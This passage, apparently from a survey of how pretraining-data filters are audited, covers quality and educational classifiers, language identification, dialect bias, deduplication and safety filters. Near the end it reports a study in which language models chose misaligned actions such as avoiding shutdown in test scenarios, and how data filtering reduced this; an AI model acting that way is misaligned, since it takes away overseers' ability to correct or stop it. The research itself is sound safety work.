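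Gururangan and colleagues came closer to holding the subject fixed by running the filter on 12,100 English exam essays, each written in response to one of eight prompts. The filter's scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' grades (0.12). Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate scored 67 points above those on the baseline prompt, while a high or low grade shifted the score by about 4 points. Subject may not fully explain the differences between prompts, because some, such as one about travelling in a group, invite personal stories and therefore a different style.

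### Ten filters on 10.3 million websites

*AboutMe* applied the same idea to the wider web. It found 10.3 million websites with an "about" page in 24 crawls from 2020 to 2023, and used that page to identify the site's topic, whether an individual or an organisation ran it, the person's occupation and the country. It then ran ten filters on another page drawn at random from the same site: four classifiers with different exemplars, the Wikipedia perplexity filter, the Gopher rules and four language identifiers.

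For most of the scoring filters, the researchers simulated keeping only the top 10% of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom 10%. A filter unrelated to topic would keep or remove 10% of the pages on each topic. The table names each topic by its most typical words.

| Filter | Topic kept most in the top 10% | Topic removed most in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier: Wikipedia, books and web pages | *news, media* (27%) | *home, homes* (21%) |
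| Classifier: pages linked from Reddit | *news, media* (32%) | *estate, real* (20%) |
| Classifier: pages cited by Wikipedia | *news, media* (28%) | *blog, like* (21%) |
| Classifier: Wikipedia | *research, university* (26%) | *service, cleaning* (22%) |
| Perplexity: Wikipedia | *law, legal* (24%) | *fashion, women* (24%) |
| Language identifier: fastText | *blog, like* (22%) | *fashion, women* (21%) |

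The three classifiers whose exemplars include many news sites kept the most news. Scores by occupation followed the same pattern. The classifier in the first row, which copies GPT-3's exemplars, put 38% of pages from news correspondents' sites in its top tenth and 33% of those from home inspectors' sites in its bottom tenth. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five filters that measure similarity to exemplars.

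To see whether wording contributed to the gap between occupations, the researchers used normalised PMI, with a cut-off of 0.1, to find each occupation's typical vocabulary. They then compared the average score of all pages from an occupation with that of the pages that used more of this vocabulary than average. The pages rich in occupational vocabulary scored higher in occupations that scored well overall, but no better or even worse in the lowest-scoring occupations. Because each comparison is within a single occupation, the differences are evidence that a page's wording affects its score independently of the site owner's job.

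A regression on topic, continent, type of owner, English-speaking country and page length confirmed that topic mattered most for the quality classifiers. Longer pages scored higher on every model-based filter except the perplexity filter, which is consistent with perplexity being an average over tokens and the other scores being sums. Individuals' pages scored higher than organisations' pages, although the researchers had expected the opposite because organisations can afford editors. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive, even when compared with individuals' pages on the same topic.

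### English pages that language identifiers reject

Language identification, like quality scores, removed some regions' pages at higher rates than others. CLD2, one of the four identifiers, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site associated with Eastern Asia as one from a site associated with Northern Europe. Topic explains part of this gap, since 29% of the Eastern Asian sites fell into a low-scoring cluster about manufacturing equipment. But when the regression controlled for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent on all four identifiers.

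The researchers read the paragraphs that the identifiers had labelled non-English and found two causes for the label. Some paragraphs were in English but contained many names of products, people or places from outside English-speaking countries. Others were in another language, because the page mixed languages or repeated its content in translation. A developer who labels each paragraph separately could keep the English parts of such pages.

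These figures probably understate the loss because *AboutMe* includes only pages that fastText had already rated as more than 50% likely to be English.

An auditor who used only keywords could easily misread this pattern. The keyword list for the removed set would contain many Chinese names and words such as *valve* and *supplier*, but it wouldn't show whether the names, the product tables or a Chinese paragraph lower on the page had determined the language identifier's label.

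### Educational filters

Many developers now use a classifier that rates how educational a page is. The best-known example produced FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of 1.3 trillion tokens. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that FineWeb-Edu's developers had the language model Llama 3 rate web pages from 0 to 5, then trained a smaller model on 450,000 of these ratings. The usual threshold for keeping a page is 3. This method relies on a written description of educational value instead of exemplar texts. DCLM, a rival corpus of 3.8 trillion tokens, still uses exemplars, which *SmolLM2* (2025) identifies as instruction-following data and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

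Recent models rely heavily on such scores. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes keeping the top 50% of text by educational score in one phase of training and the top 35% in the next. *Apertus* (2025) reports that its developers skipped toxicity filtering for FineWeb-Edu because they considered it already filtered, so the educational score also served as a toxicity filter for that text.

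In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) examined how both classifiers change a corpus. They labelled 200 billion tokens of web text with 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorial or comment section. Both classifiers raised the shares of text about science, health, history and politics, and of academic writing and tutorials. DCLM's classifier kept much more text about entertainment and games than the other did, and more comment sections and creative writing.

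They then tested how much of each filter's benefit came from this change in the mix. They drew random documents in the same proportions of topics and formats as the filtered text, and trained models of one billion parameters on them:

| Training data | Average benchmark accuracy | Share of the filter's gain | Perplexity on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 51.6% | | 12.1 |
| FineWeb-Edu filter | 54.2% | 100% | 14.7 |
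| Random, same mix as FineWeb-Edu | 53.8% | 84% | 12.9 |
| DCLM filter | 55.1% | 100% | 14.0 |
| Random, same mix as DCLM | 52.8% | 35% | 12.5 |

Most of FineWeb-Edu's benchmark gain thus came from its choice of topics and formats. But the new mix accounts for only 0.8 points of the 2.6-point rise in perplexity, so most of the change in the text happened *within* topics and formats, and an audit that reported only topic shares would miss it. Auditors could use the same matched random samples as a baseline for word counts, because any word rarer in the filtered text than in the matched sample became rarer for some reason other than its broad topic or format.

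In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested whether a page's style affects its FineWeb-Edu score. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, told it to preserve the information, and scored both versions. The average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and it rose in all 26 subject areas they tested. At the threshold of 3, about 6% of pages changed from rejected to accepted, or 7% according to the paper's abstract. However, rewriting a page also removes clutter and corrects grammar. Without a second rewrite in another clean style, it is unclear how much of the effect is specific to Wikipedia's style.

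There is less evidence about the content of the rejected pages. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports that, in the samples its researchers read, most low-scoring pages had real faults, but a "non-negligible amount" held useful information that wasn't presented as teaching. *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) charts a corpus's topics before and after a similar filter. *Edu-QuRating* (2026), which proposes a successor to FineWeb-Edu, reports higher average benchmark scores in single training runs, but such scores can't show what the new filter discards.

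Quality filters can also increase benchmark contamination. *Gaperon* (2025) planted benchmark questions among web documents and found that DCLM's classifier ranked them near the top. Keeping only the top 5% of documents would make leaked questions about 20 times as frequent in the remaining data, the largest increase possible for a filter that keeps 5%.

Developers can limit the loss of whole subjects by comparing a page's quality score only with those of other pages on the same topic. *Olmo 3* discarded the lowest-scoring 40% within each topic instead of setting one threshold for the whole corpus. This protects the topics on the developers' list but not a dialect or style that scores badly in all of them.

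### African American Language in corpora and filters

*Data Caricatures* applied the dialect model used on C4 to 12 pretraining corpora and measured the share of documents it labelled as African American Language. The share ranged from 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered, to 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. It was about 0.03% in FineWeb, the source of FineWeb-Edu, so the educational filter seems to have cut the share to about a thirtieth. But the labels are unreliable, as they were for C4. An educational filter should remove the mislabelled lists of search terms and artists' names, so the share of real dialect could have fallen by much less or much more.

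The researchers also ran 16 filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents that the model had confidently labelled as African American or white mainstream English. Thirteen filters, including the language identifier and the toxicity classifier, gave the African American English documents lower average scores. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as an exemplar. Of the other 12 filters, which included FineWeb-Edu's classifier and several that ask a language model to rate a page, 11 also gave these documents lower scores.

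Dialect may not be the cause. The native speakers' check on C4 showed that even the model's confident labels are mostly wrong. The African American documents were also shorter on average and probably differed in subject. Music could explain the Wikipedia exceptions, since *AboutMe*'s Wikipedia classifier kept music pages at twice the neutral rate. The comparison also used average scores, and groups with different averages can still lose similar shares of their documents at a particular threshold.

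A second experiment compared three sources of African American Language: transcribed conversations, hip hop lyrics and tweets. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. The dialect is broadly the same in all three, so these gaps come from *register* (the kind of language that suits a situation), subject and length. Neither experiment varied the dialect while keeping register and subject the same.

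### Separating topic, register and dialect

A keyword list from any of these filters would mix the effects of topic, register and dialect. If *finna*, a dialect form of "going to", appeared near the top, the filter might have removed pages about music, informal pages or pages in the dialect. The invented example below shows how to separate topic from the other two.

| | Share of dialect pages | Removal rate | Share of mainstream pages | Removal rate |
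|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 70% | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Local news | 30% | 30% | 90% | 20% |
| All pages | 100% | 51% | 100% | 23% |

The filter's removal rate is 28 percentage points higher for dialect pages than for mainstream pages, but only 10 points higher within each topic. If the dialect pages had the same mix of topics as the mainstream ones, the filter would remove 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 30% = 33% of them, so topic accounts for 18 of the 28 points. The remaining 10 could reflect register, for instance if more of the dialect news pages were readers' comments. Regression makes the same kind of adjustment for many features at once, and stratified permutation tests make it when testing significance.

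The audit should report both gaps, because the first measures the loss and the second helps explain it. A developer could recover most of the lost text by keeping more music pages.

Adjusting for topic can also hide the effect the auditor is looking for. Researchers often build topics from the words on a page, as in *AboutMe*, where one cluster's most typical words are *blog*, *like* and *love*. That cluster reflects a register at least as much as a subject. If a cluster formed around dialect words, comparing pages only within it would remove the effect of dialect as well as topic. Subject labels that don't depend on individual words, such as a site's entry in a web directory, are safer.

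Paired texts avoid the problem by keeping subject and length nearly the same. People who speak both varieties could write the same restaurant review or news item in each, and the auditor would score both versions with the filter. A consistent gap within pairs would be evidence that dialect affects the score. Human writers are preferable to a language model because a model might exaggerate the dialect. A few hundred pairs can show whether the within-topic gap is likely to come from dialect, but not how much dialect text a filter removed from a crawl.

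## What deduplication removes

Deduplication removes a page when another page in the corpus matches it, whereas blocklists, classifiers and quality scores depend only on what the page itself contains. The removed text usually survives in another copy, so a keyword list for the removed set can't be read as a list of lost content. An audit has to find the cases where no copy of the text remains.

### Exact copies, near copies and repeated passages

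*Exact deduplication* removes documents that match another document character for character. A program computes a hash, a short code derived from the text, for each document and keeps one document per code. In *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, this step cut 48.8 billion documents to 40.2 billion. *CMASS* (2026) lists the 20 largest groups of exact duplicates in the pretraining corpus ClimbMix, and two of these groups have the same visible text but are counted separately because they differ by one whitespace character.

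*MinHash* finds near copies. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, describe the version they used for the web corpus FineWeb:

1. Split each document into overlapping five-word sequences.
2. Apply 112 hash functions to every sequence and keep the lowest value from each function. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same lowest value equals their similarity *s*, which is the number of distinct sequences they share divided by the number found in either.
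3. Divide the 112 values into 14 groups of eight. Two documents match if all eight values agree in at least one group.
4. Join matching documents into clusters and keep one document from each at random.

Two documents with similarity *s* match with probability 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴, which is 56% at a similarity of 0.7 and 92% at 0.8. Two documents that don't match each other can still end up in one cluster if both match a third. The settings also affect how much text is removed. *From Data to Device* (Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues, 2026) tried six combinations on the same 2.7 million documents, and the share removed ranged from 17.8% to 22.5%.

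*Substring deduplication* removes repeated passages from within documents. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) joined all documents into one sequence and sorted every suffix, meaning the text from a given position to the end. Suffixes that start with the same passage are next to each other in the sorted list, so one pass finds every repeat of 50 tokens or more.

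Accounts of this method differ on whether a copy survives. Lee and colleagues write that they remove a shared passage from one of the two documents. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), which tested their models, says the method deletes any 50-token string that occurred more than once. That would leave no copy.

Splitting the work among machines can also eliminate every copy of a passage. Sorting a whole web corpus takes a lot of computing resources, so developers divide it into shards and process each separately. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse one program that works this way in *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining*. If a passage occurs more than once in a shard, the program deletes every copy in that shard. If *C* copies fall at random into *N* shards, the expected number of survivors is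 *C*(1 − 1/*N*)^(*C* − 1). With 100 shards, a passage with 10 copies keeps about 9 and one with 100 copies keeps about 37, but one with 1,000 copies will probably disappear. An audit of substring deduplication should therefore begin by checking whether the most repeated passages still exist anywhere in the retained set.

### A notice on 1,000 pages

Suppose a corpus of a billion tokens includes 1,000 identical pages that contain only a library's notice about fines, and exact deduplication keeps one of them. The notice uses the word *overdue* once. The word also occurs once on each of 1,000 other pages, none of which has a duplicate. Across the whole corpus, deduplication removes 10 million tokens.

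*Overdue* then has 999 occurrences in the removed set and 1,001 in the retained set. Its G² is about 6,450 and its log ratio is 6.63, so it would rank near the top of a keyword list, but the corpus still has at least one copy of every sentence that contained the word. The table compares this case with a filter that removes 999 of 2,000 different pages containing the word.

| | Deduplication removes 999 copies | A filter removes 999 different pages |
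|---|---|---|
| Log ratio of *overdue* | 6.63 | 6.63 |
| Frequency per million, before and after | 2.00, 1.01 | 2.00, 1.01 |
| Documents with the word, before and after | 2,000, 1,001 | 2,000, 1,001 |
| Most copies of any page with the word, before and after | 1,000, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Five-word sequences containing the word that are lost altogether | 0 | up to 4,995 |

Only the last two rows distinguish the cases. Deduplication did change the training data, which now contains *overdue* half as often and the notice once instead of 1,000 times. The word's dispersion changed too. If all the notices were on one library's site, that site's share of the word's occurrences fell from 50% to 0.1%.

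Comparing word frequencies before and after suits deduplication because it shows how the model's exposure to a word changes, though it is a weak test for most light filters. If every page containing a word has *c* copies, the word keeps 1/*c* of its occurrences, and its relative frequency is multiplied by (1/*c*)/(1 − *D*), where *D* is the share of all tokens removed. Exact deduplication in *Olmo 3* removed about two thirds of the documents that reached it. If it removed the same share of tokens, words on pages with no duplicates would have become three times as frequent, whatever the pages' quality, while words on pages with three copies would have stayed the same and those on pages with 30 copies would have fallen to a tenth.

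### Counting copies

The distribution of cluster sizes shows whether the removed documents are many copies of a few texts or single copies of many texts. Deduplication keeps one document per cluster, so the number removed is the number of documents in clusters minus the number of clusters. For example, *SomaliWeb v1* reports 196,575 documents in 82,679 near-duplicate clusters, so MinHash removed 113,896.

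Counting every duplicated document as removed overstates the loss, because deduplication keeps one copy of each text. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's in My Big Data?* that about half of the documents in the RedPajama corpus were duplicates, but their count included the copies that deduplication would keep. Removing only the extra copies would cut the corpus by about a quarter if every duplicated text occurred exactly twice, and by nearly half if each occurred many times.

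*Institutional Books* (2026) gives an unusually complete distribution of duplicate cluster sizes for 983,003 digitised library books. Their 1.39 billion paragraphs contained 51.2 million clusters of near-duplicates. Pairs made up 78% of the clusters, and only 85 clusters had more than 1,000 copies. The two largest, with 21,056 and 19,072 copies, were versions of a library notice about a fine of five cents a day. The developers deleted every copy in both clusters. They kept and labelled all other duplicates so that users can decide what to do with them.

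An outside auditor can't estimate copy counts from a small sample. Penedo and colleagues simulated 100 identical crawls totalling 20 trillion tokens. In a random sample of one billion tokens, almost every document appeared unique, although each had 100 copies in the full data. Developers should therefore record the size of each cluster of duplicates when they deduplicate. *Fine PT-PT Web* describes software that can keep every copy and add only its cluster's label and size.

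### Words lost from near copies

MinHash deduplication can eliminate a word sequence from a corpus, whereas exact deduplication always keeps a copy because it only removes identical documents. Two documents of equal length with a Jaccard similarity of 0.8 share about 89% of their five-word sequences, so about 11% of the sequences in the removed document are missing from the one kept. Changing one word alters up to five sequences, so about 11 scattered word changes on a 500-word page could produce this difference.

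Lee and colleagues found that many near-duplicates in C4 and Wikipedia were computer-generated pages that differed only in names of places, businesses and products, or in dates. Those words may be the most informative on the page. Two of their examples from C4 advertise flights with the same template, one from Halifax to Basel and the other from Maui to Dubrovnik. Keeping only the first page would remove an occurrence of *Dubrovnik* but leave the advertising copy.

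To find such losses, an auditor can list the word sequences that occur in each removed document but nowhere in the retained set, then run a keyness test on their words. For the flight pages, the list would contain place names instead of *book* and *flight*. It would also reveal documents that MinHash matched by mistake. Reflection's developers accept some false positives so that they can run deduplication quickly and often.

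The choice of which copy to keep determines what is lost. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that keeping the most recent copy left less than 20% of the pages collected around 2020. A keyword list for the removed set would probably include old dates, even where newer copies preserve the rest of the text. According to *K2-V2*, small clusters of duplicates typically contain successive versions of one document, such as a staff list. Its developers also prefer recent copies, so the names of former staff could disappear.

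### Templates, news, quotations and scripture

The kind of text removed varies with the number of copies. Wang and colleagues inspected passages that were still repeated after MinHash removed near-duplicate documents. The most frequent were mainly page templates, navigation menus, licences and advertisements, while those with few copies included ordinary paragraphs, quotations and reposted articles. *K2-V2* reports that clusters of 1,000 or more documents usually contain disclaimers or terms and conditions. The largest group in *CMASS* was a research portal's page template with no research content.

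Developers use near-duplicate matching as well as exact matching to find documents that are almost identical, such as licences. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* reports that MinHash, a near-duplicate method, is good at finding licences that differ only in the names they contain. Deduplication keeps the legal wording in one copy but may remove the names in the others.

Deduplication removes a larger share of news than of most other text because many sites publish the same agency story. Lee and colleagues identified 13.6% of documents in the news corpus RealNews as near-duplicates, compared with 3.0% in C4 and 0.4% in English Wikipedia. In another news corpus, two versions of a story were identical except that one began with a place name and the other with the initials of the Associated Press. Keeping only the first version would remove the credit to the Associated Press.

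"Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better" did much to establish deduplication as a standard step. It showed that C4 still contained 61,036 copies of a 61-word passage about wedding designs after its developers had tried to remove duplicates, and that models trained on deduplicated text copied about a tenth as much training data as models trained on the original text. But the researchers state that they did not focus on what kind of text was removed or investigate the drawbacks of removing it. They warn that substring deduplication could delete attributions, which often recur across documents, while keeping the attributed content.

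Deduplication can also remove quotations. A 50-token threshold would keep a short verse or slogan but could cut a long extract from an essay that discusses it. The extract might remain in other documents, but the essay would no longer contain it. An audit could detect this by counting the documents that quote the passage before and after deduplication, but not by checking only that the passage still exists in the corpus.

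The evidence on religious texts is indirect. *FineWeb2* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2025) built corpora for 1,868 combinations of language and script. In 1,320 of them, more than half of the documents came from sites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. These counts were made after deduplication, so they show that such text can still dominate a corpus, but not how much of it was removed. For a small language, an auditor could count the distinct verses and the sites that publish them before and after deduplication. This would help show whether the step removed only extra copies of a chapter or also a second translation that MinHash matched to the first.

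### Deduplicating within and across crawls

FineWeb started with about 36 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. Applying MinHash across all the crawls, from newest to oldest, left 4 trillion tokens. A model trained on a sample of this text did little better than one trained on text that had not been deduplicated. Deduplicating each crawl separately instead left 20 trillion tokens, and the resulting model did as well as one trained on RefinedWeb, a strong existing corpus.

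To find out why, Penedo and colleagues examined a crawl from 2013. Deduplication across crawls had kept about 31 billion of its tokens and removed about 460 billion. They deduplicated the removed text by itself, which left 171 billion tokens, and trained one model on that text and another on the kept text. The model trained on the removed text scored higher. They also read samples of both and found that the kept text had more advertisements, incoherent keyword lists and bad formatting.

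The pages removed from the 2013 crawl had matches in later crawls, so their removal doesn't mean that the full corpus lost its better pages. The text that remained appeared in no later crawl. Deduplicating across crawls changed the balance between these two kinds of text. A page found in 50 crawls counts once after deduplication across crawls but up to 50 times after deduplication within them, while a page of keywords found in one crawl counts once either way. The developers don't report word counts for the removed and remaining parts of the 2013 crawl. A keyness comparison would have shown which words were typical of lasting pages and which of short-lived ones, and how much weight each group lost.

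Lighter forms of deduplication across crawls, applied after deduplicating within each crawl, also removed most of the tokens. Keeping one document per web address removed 71.5%, and keeping one copy of each line removed 77.8%. Models trained on the results did worse than models trained on data deduplicated only within crawls.

FineWeb2 deduplicated documents across crawls but recorded the size of each cluster of duplicates. Later quality filters removed unusually large shares of both the documents with no duplicates and those with the most. The developers then repeated documents from the cluster sizes that had lost the smallest shares to the filters, up to ten times each. An auditor of such a corpus needs to multiply each document's word counts by its number of repeats, because the stored files no longer show how often the model reads each text.

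### The order of deduplication and filtering

Developers disagree on whether to deduplicate or filter first. FineWeb2's developers deduplicated before applying quality filters so that each filtering experiment would show the final result. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes deduplicating before safety filtering. Gold and colleagues first ran the filters that needed less compute, and deduplication then removed 49% of the remaining documents.

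As with other filters, the order of the steps determines which one removes a page, even if the final corpus is the same. Suppose 10,000 pages include 1,000 copies of a spam notice and 9,000 other pages, all distinct, and a filter rejects the notice and 90 of the other pages.

| | Filter first | Deduplication first |
|---|---|---|
| Pages removed by the filter | 1,090 of 10,000 (10.9%) | 91 of 9,001 (1.0%) |
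| Pages removed by deduplication | 0 of 8,910 | 999 of 10,000 (10.0%) |
| Notice's share of the pages the filter removed | 92% | 1% |
| Pages left | 8,910 | 8,910 |

If the filter runs before deduplication, its keyword list consists mostly of words from the notice. If it runs after, its list reflects the 90 other pages, and words from the notice dominate the list for deduplication.

With near copies, the order of the steps can also change the final corpus. Suppose an article has ten versions, one of which has a blocked word in a reader's comment. If the blocklist runs first, it removes that version and deduplication keeps one of the other nine. If deduplication runs first and picks a version at random, it has a one in ten chance of keeping the version with the blocked word, which the blocklist then removes. Neither audit would reveal that the whole article is gone, because the deduplication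 audit would show one surviving copy and the blocklist audit would show one page removed. To find such cases, an auditor has to follow each cluster to the end of the pipeline and count the clusters with no surviving member.

### Collapsing duplicates before other tests

Duplicates also distort keyness tests for other filters. If a blocklist removes 1,000 copies of a page, a permutation test that shuffles documents treats them as 1,000 separate pieces of evidence, but the effective sample size is closer to one because the filter applied the same rule to the same text each time. Sharoff's method of capping a word's count within each document doesn't help, because each copy may contain the word only once.

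The auditor should therefore group duplicates across the removed and retained sets and count each group once. If a filter based on web addresses removes some copies and keeps others, the auditor can give each copy an equal fraction of one count and resample whole groups, as with hosts. Grouping near copies would hide the names and dates that differ between them, so grouping only exact copies is safer when those details matter.

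Removing duplicate documents still leaves repeated passages. In the corpus Wang and colleagues examined after MinHash deduplication, lines that occurred more than 20 times made up 11.1% of the text. Elazar and colleagues found that the most common ten-word sequences in C4 included a phrase inviting readers to follow responses to a blog post. To measure what a filter removed from articles rather than from the menus around them, an auditor should also count each repeated line only once. The audit should report counts that include every copy too, since a model trains on every copy that remains.

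## What filters built for safety remove

Some developers filter pretraining data to keep a model from learning information they consider dangerous, most often knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. OpenAI said it had filtered the data for its 2025 open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Training a model to refuse dangerous questions doesn't remove the knowledge, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the refusals away. If the model was never trained on the dangerous material, there is less knowledge to recover. Some newer filters target text about AI systems that deceive or attack people, because a model trained on it might imitate those systems.

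An audit of a safety filter has to look for both *residual content*, which is target text that the filter missed, and *collateral loss*, which is other text that it removed. Collateral loss is all in the removed set, where word comparisons work well. Residual content is much harder to find because it is scattered through a far larger retained set.

### A two-stage filter for biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe a filter in unusual detail. They wanted to remove advanced biology that relates to biological threats but is harmless in itself, as a stand-in for more dangerous knowledge. WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions, tests for this stand-in knowledge.

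Their blocklist has 6,178 terms, mostly technical vocabulary from virology, immunology and laboratory work. A language model extracted candidate terms from 15,231 papers on the target topics and checked that each was relevant to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if target papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences in a collection that also included general biology papers. This is a simple form of keyness with a low cutoff. General biology papers outnumbered target papers by roughly three to one, so a term could pass if it was only about twice as common in the target papers. Because the reference corpus consisted of scientific papers, the cutoff did not reflect how often a term appears in news or other ordinary web pages.

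If a document contains two or more blocked terms, the filter can either remove it or send it to a classifier that estimates how likely it is to be about the targeted topic. The researchers tried both options on their pretraining data and on the data for midtraining, a shorter second phase with more scientific text.

| Filter | Pretraining documents removed | Midtraining documents removed |
|---|---|---|
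| Blocklist alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| Blocklist, then classifier with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

At a threshold of 0.0105, the filter removes documents that the classifier gives only about a 1% chance of containing the targeted content. In one version, the researchers replaced the midtraining documents they removed with others flagged by the blocklist but not by the classifier, which kept the amount of scientific text about the same. A before-and-after comparison of that data would therefore understate how much biology text the filter removed.

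They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the results. On WMDP-Bio questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone, accuracy fell from 43% without filtering to 35% with the blocklist. When the model rated each answer separately, accuracy fell from 36% to 24%, which is about chance. Average scores on four general benchmarks barely changed (56.1% and 55.5%). The filtered models also resisted attempts to teach them the missing material through 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of it.

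### The blocklist's precision on web pages

The researchers did not measure how accurately their filters classified the training data. On a labelled test set, the blocklist flagged 98% of the target documents (its *recall*), and 44% of the documents it flagged were targets (its *precision*).

Neither figure applies to the web. The only web pages in the test set were ones the blocklist had already flagged, so the test could not show what the blocklist misses. The other target documents were scientific papers or a language model's rewrites of them as articles, lectures and exams. Targets also made up 36% of the test set, a far higher share than in a web crawl.

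The labelled web pages allow a rough estimate of the blocklist's precision. A language model labelled about 75,000 pages that the blocklist had flagged, and classed 11% as targets. If those pages were a random sample and the labels were correct, about 31 million of the 35 million pretraining documents that the blocklist removed were collateral loss. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier also confirmed 11% of the flagged documents, but it was trained partly on the same labels, so this isn't independent evidence.

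O'Brien and colleagues printed twelve documents that the classifier had reviewed and still removed, two chosen at random from each of six sources in the midtraining data. The documents include a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave of COVID-19, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a programmer's question about protecting compiled code. The researchers found that non-technical writing about the pandemic was a common false positive. A keyness list would probably have shown this, with words such as *lockdown* and *postponed* ranking high alongside virology terms. Twelve documents are too few to estimate an error rate, but a random sample of several hundred would be enough.

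### Precision when the target is rare

A classifier can be accurate and still remove mostly the wrong documents. Suppose a corpus of 10 million documents contains 1,000 targets, and a classifier flags 95% of the targets and 1% of everything else. It labels 99% of documents correctly, but it flags 950 targets and 99,990 other documents, so its precision is 0.9%.

In general, if *p* is the share of documents that are targets, *s* the share of targets that the classifier flags and *f* the share of other documents that it flags, then

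precision = *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *s* = 95% and *f* = 1%, precision depends heavily on how common the target is:

| Targets in the corpus | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% |

A developer who tested this classifier on equal numbers of target and non-target documents would report 99% precision, but its precision on the example corpus would be below 1%.

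A keyword list can hide a filter's low precision. Suppose all documents are the same length, and a technical word occurs once in each target document and nowhere else. If the filter removes 95% of the word's occurrences and 1% of all tokens, the word has a log ratio of 10.9. The target vocabulary would therefore be at the top of the list even if fewer than one in 100 removed documents were a target. To estimate precision, an auditor has to read a random sample of the removed documents.

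Random sampling doesn't work for measuring the targeted content that remains after filtering. The classifier missed 50 targets among the 9.9 million retained documents, so a random sample of 10,000 would have only about a 5% chance of including one. Finding none would be consistent with as many as 3,000 remaining targets, three times the number in the original corpus.

The auditor should instead search where misses are most likely, such as among documents that scored just below the classifier's threshold. The blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* keeps any document with only one blocked term, so a good first step is a concordance of those terms in the retained set. An auditor can also plant known target documents in the input set and count how many the filter keeps.

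### Synthetic test documents and real pages

Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic found that good results on test documents did not carry over to real training data (*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, 2025). They were trying to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write harmful and harmless ones. The best classifier, a large model that followed written rules, had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94.

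The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small one, and also tried having the large one double-check what the small one flagged. The combination slightly raised the trained model's score on hazardous knowledge instead of lowering it. The researchers suggest that real documents may differ from the synthetic ones they had used to test the classifiers.

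The small classifier worked better alone, lowering accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% (guessing would give 25%) without a significant drop on tests of harmless abilities. The researchers read samples of the flagged documents and found that they matched the target. They don't report how many they read, what share of the data they removed or whether they checked any unflagged documents.

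The filtered model kept two thirds of its margin above guessing. It may have learned from documents the filter missed, or answered from general science that the filter was supposed to keep. The test score is consistent with both explanations.

Two of the other methods that Chen and colleagues tried resemble corpus comparison. One measured how densely a document mentions names from a list of hazardous entities. Adding this measure to the small classifier brought no consistent benefit, perhaps because the classifier already caught most documents that scored high on it. The other compared how well two language models, one specialised in harmful text, predict a document. A document gets a high score if the specialised model predicts it much better than the other model does. This is similar to scoring a document by adding up the log ratios of its words.

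### Text about misbehaving AI

The blocklist in *Alignment Pretraining* has 685 terms in nine categories. It flagged 9.30% of the pretraining data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. The filter flags any document that contains one of 221 terms, which include general AI vocabulary and the names of fictional rogue AIs, AI companies and AI safety organisations. The remaining terms flag a document only in pairs, when a word for an intelligent entity, such as *robot*, and a negative or risk-related word, such as *dangerous*, both appear anywhere in the text.

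The researchers favoured recall over precision. They designed the list to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of hostile AI or other non-human intelligence while flagging less than 10% of the data, so its perfect score on those examples isn't an independent estimate of recall. They had also found many of the examples by searching for science fiction terms, so the set probably underrepresents stories that describe hostile machines in other words.

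Refilling brought the filtered pretraining data back to 500 billion tokens, of which 453.5 billion were unique. The researchers gave the trained models scenarios drawn from writing about AI safety and had them choose between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as avoiding a shutdown. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action before any chat training.

| Training data | Scenarios from articles | Scenarios from a textbook |
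|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus synthetic documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

After chat training, the filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven capability tests, compared with 0.49 for the unfiltered model. The largest drop was on a test of character-level understanding, from 0.33 to 0.28. The researchers trained only one model on each dataset, so differences this small could come from random variation between training runs.

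Filtering clearly changed the models' choices, but it removed neutral and favourable writing about AI along with the hostile kind, so the results can't show that hostile portrayals alone caused the difference. Adding good examples had a much larger effect than filtering, and the researchers suggest that developers may do better by adding them than by trying to remove every bad example.

### Ordinary writing about technology and fiction

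*Alignment Pretraining* reports that the flagged documents mainly cover science, software, biology and ecology, and military or government topics. It does not estimate how many of them discuss misbehaving AI.

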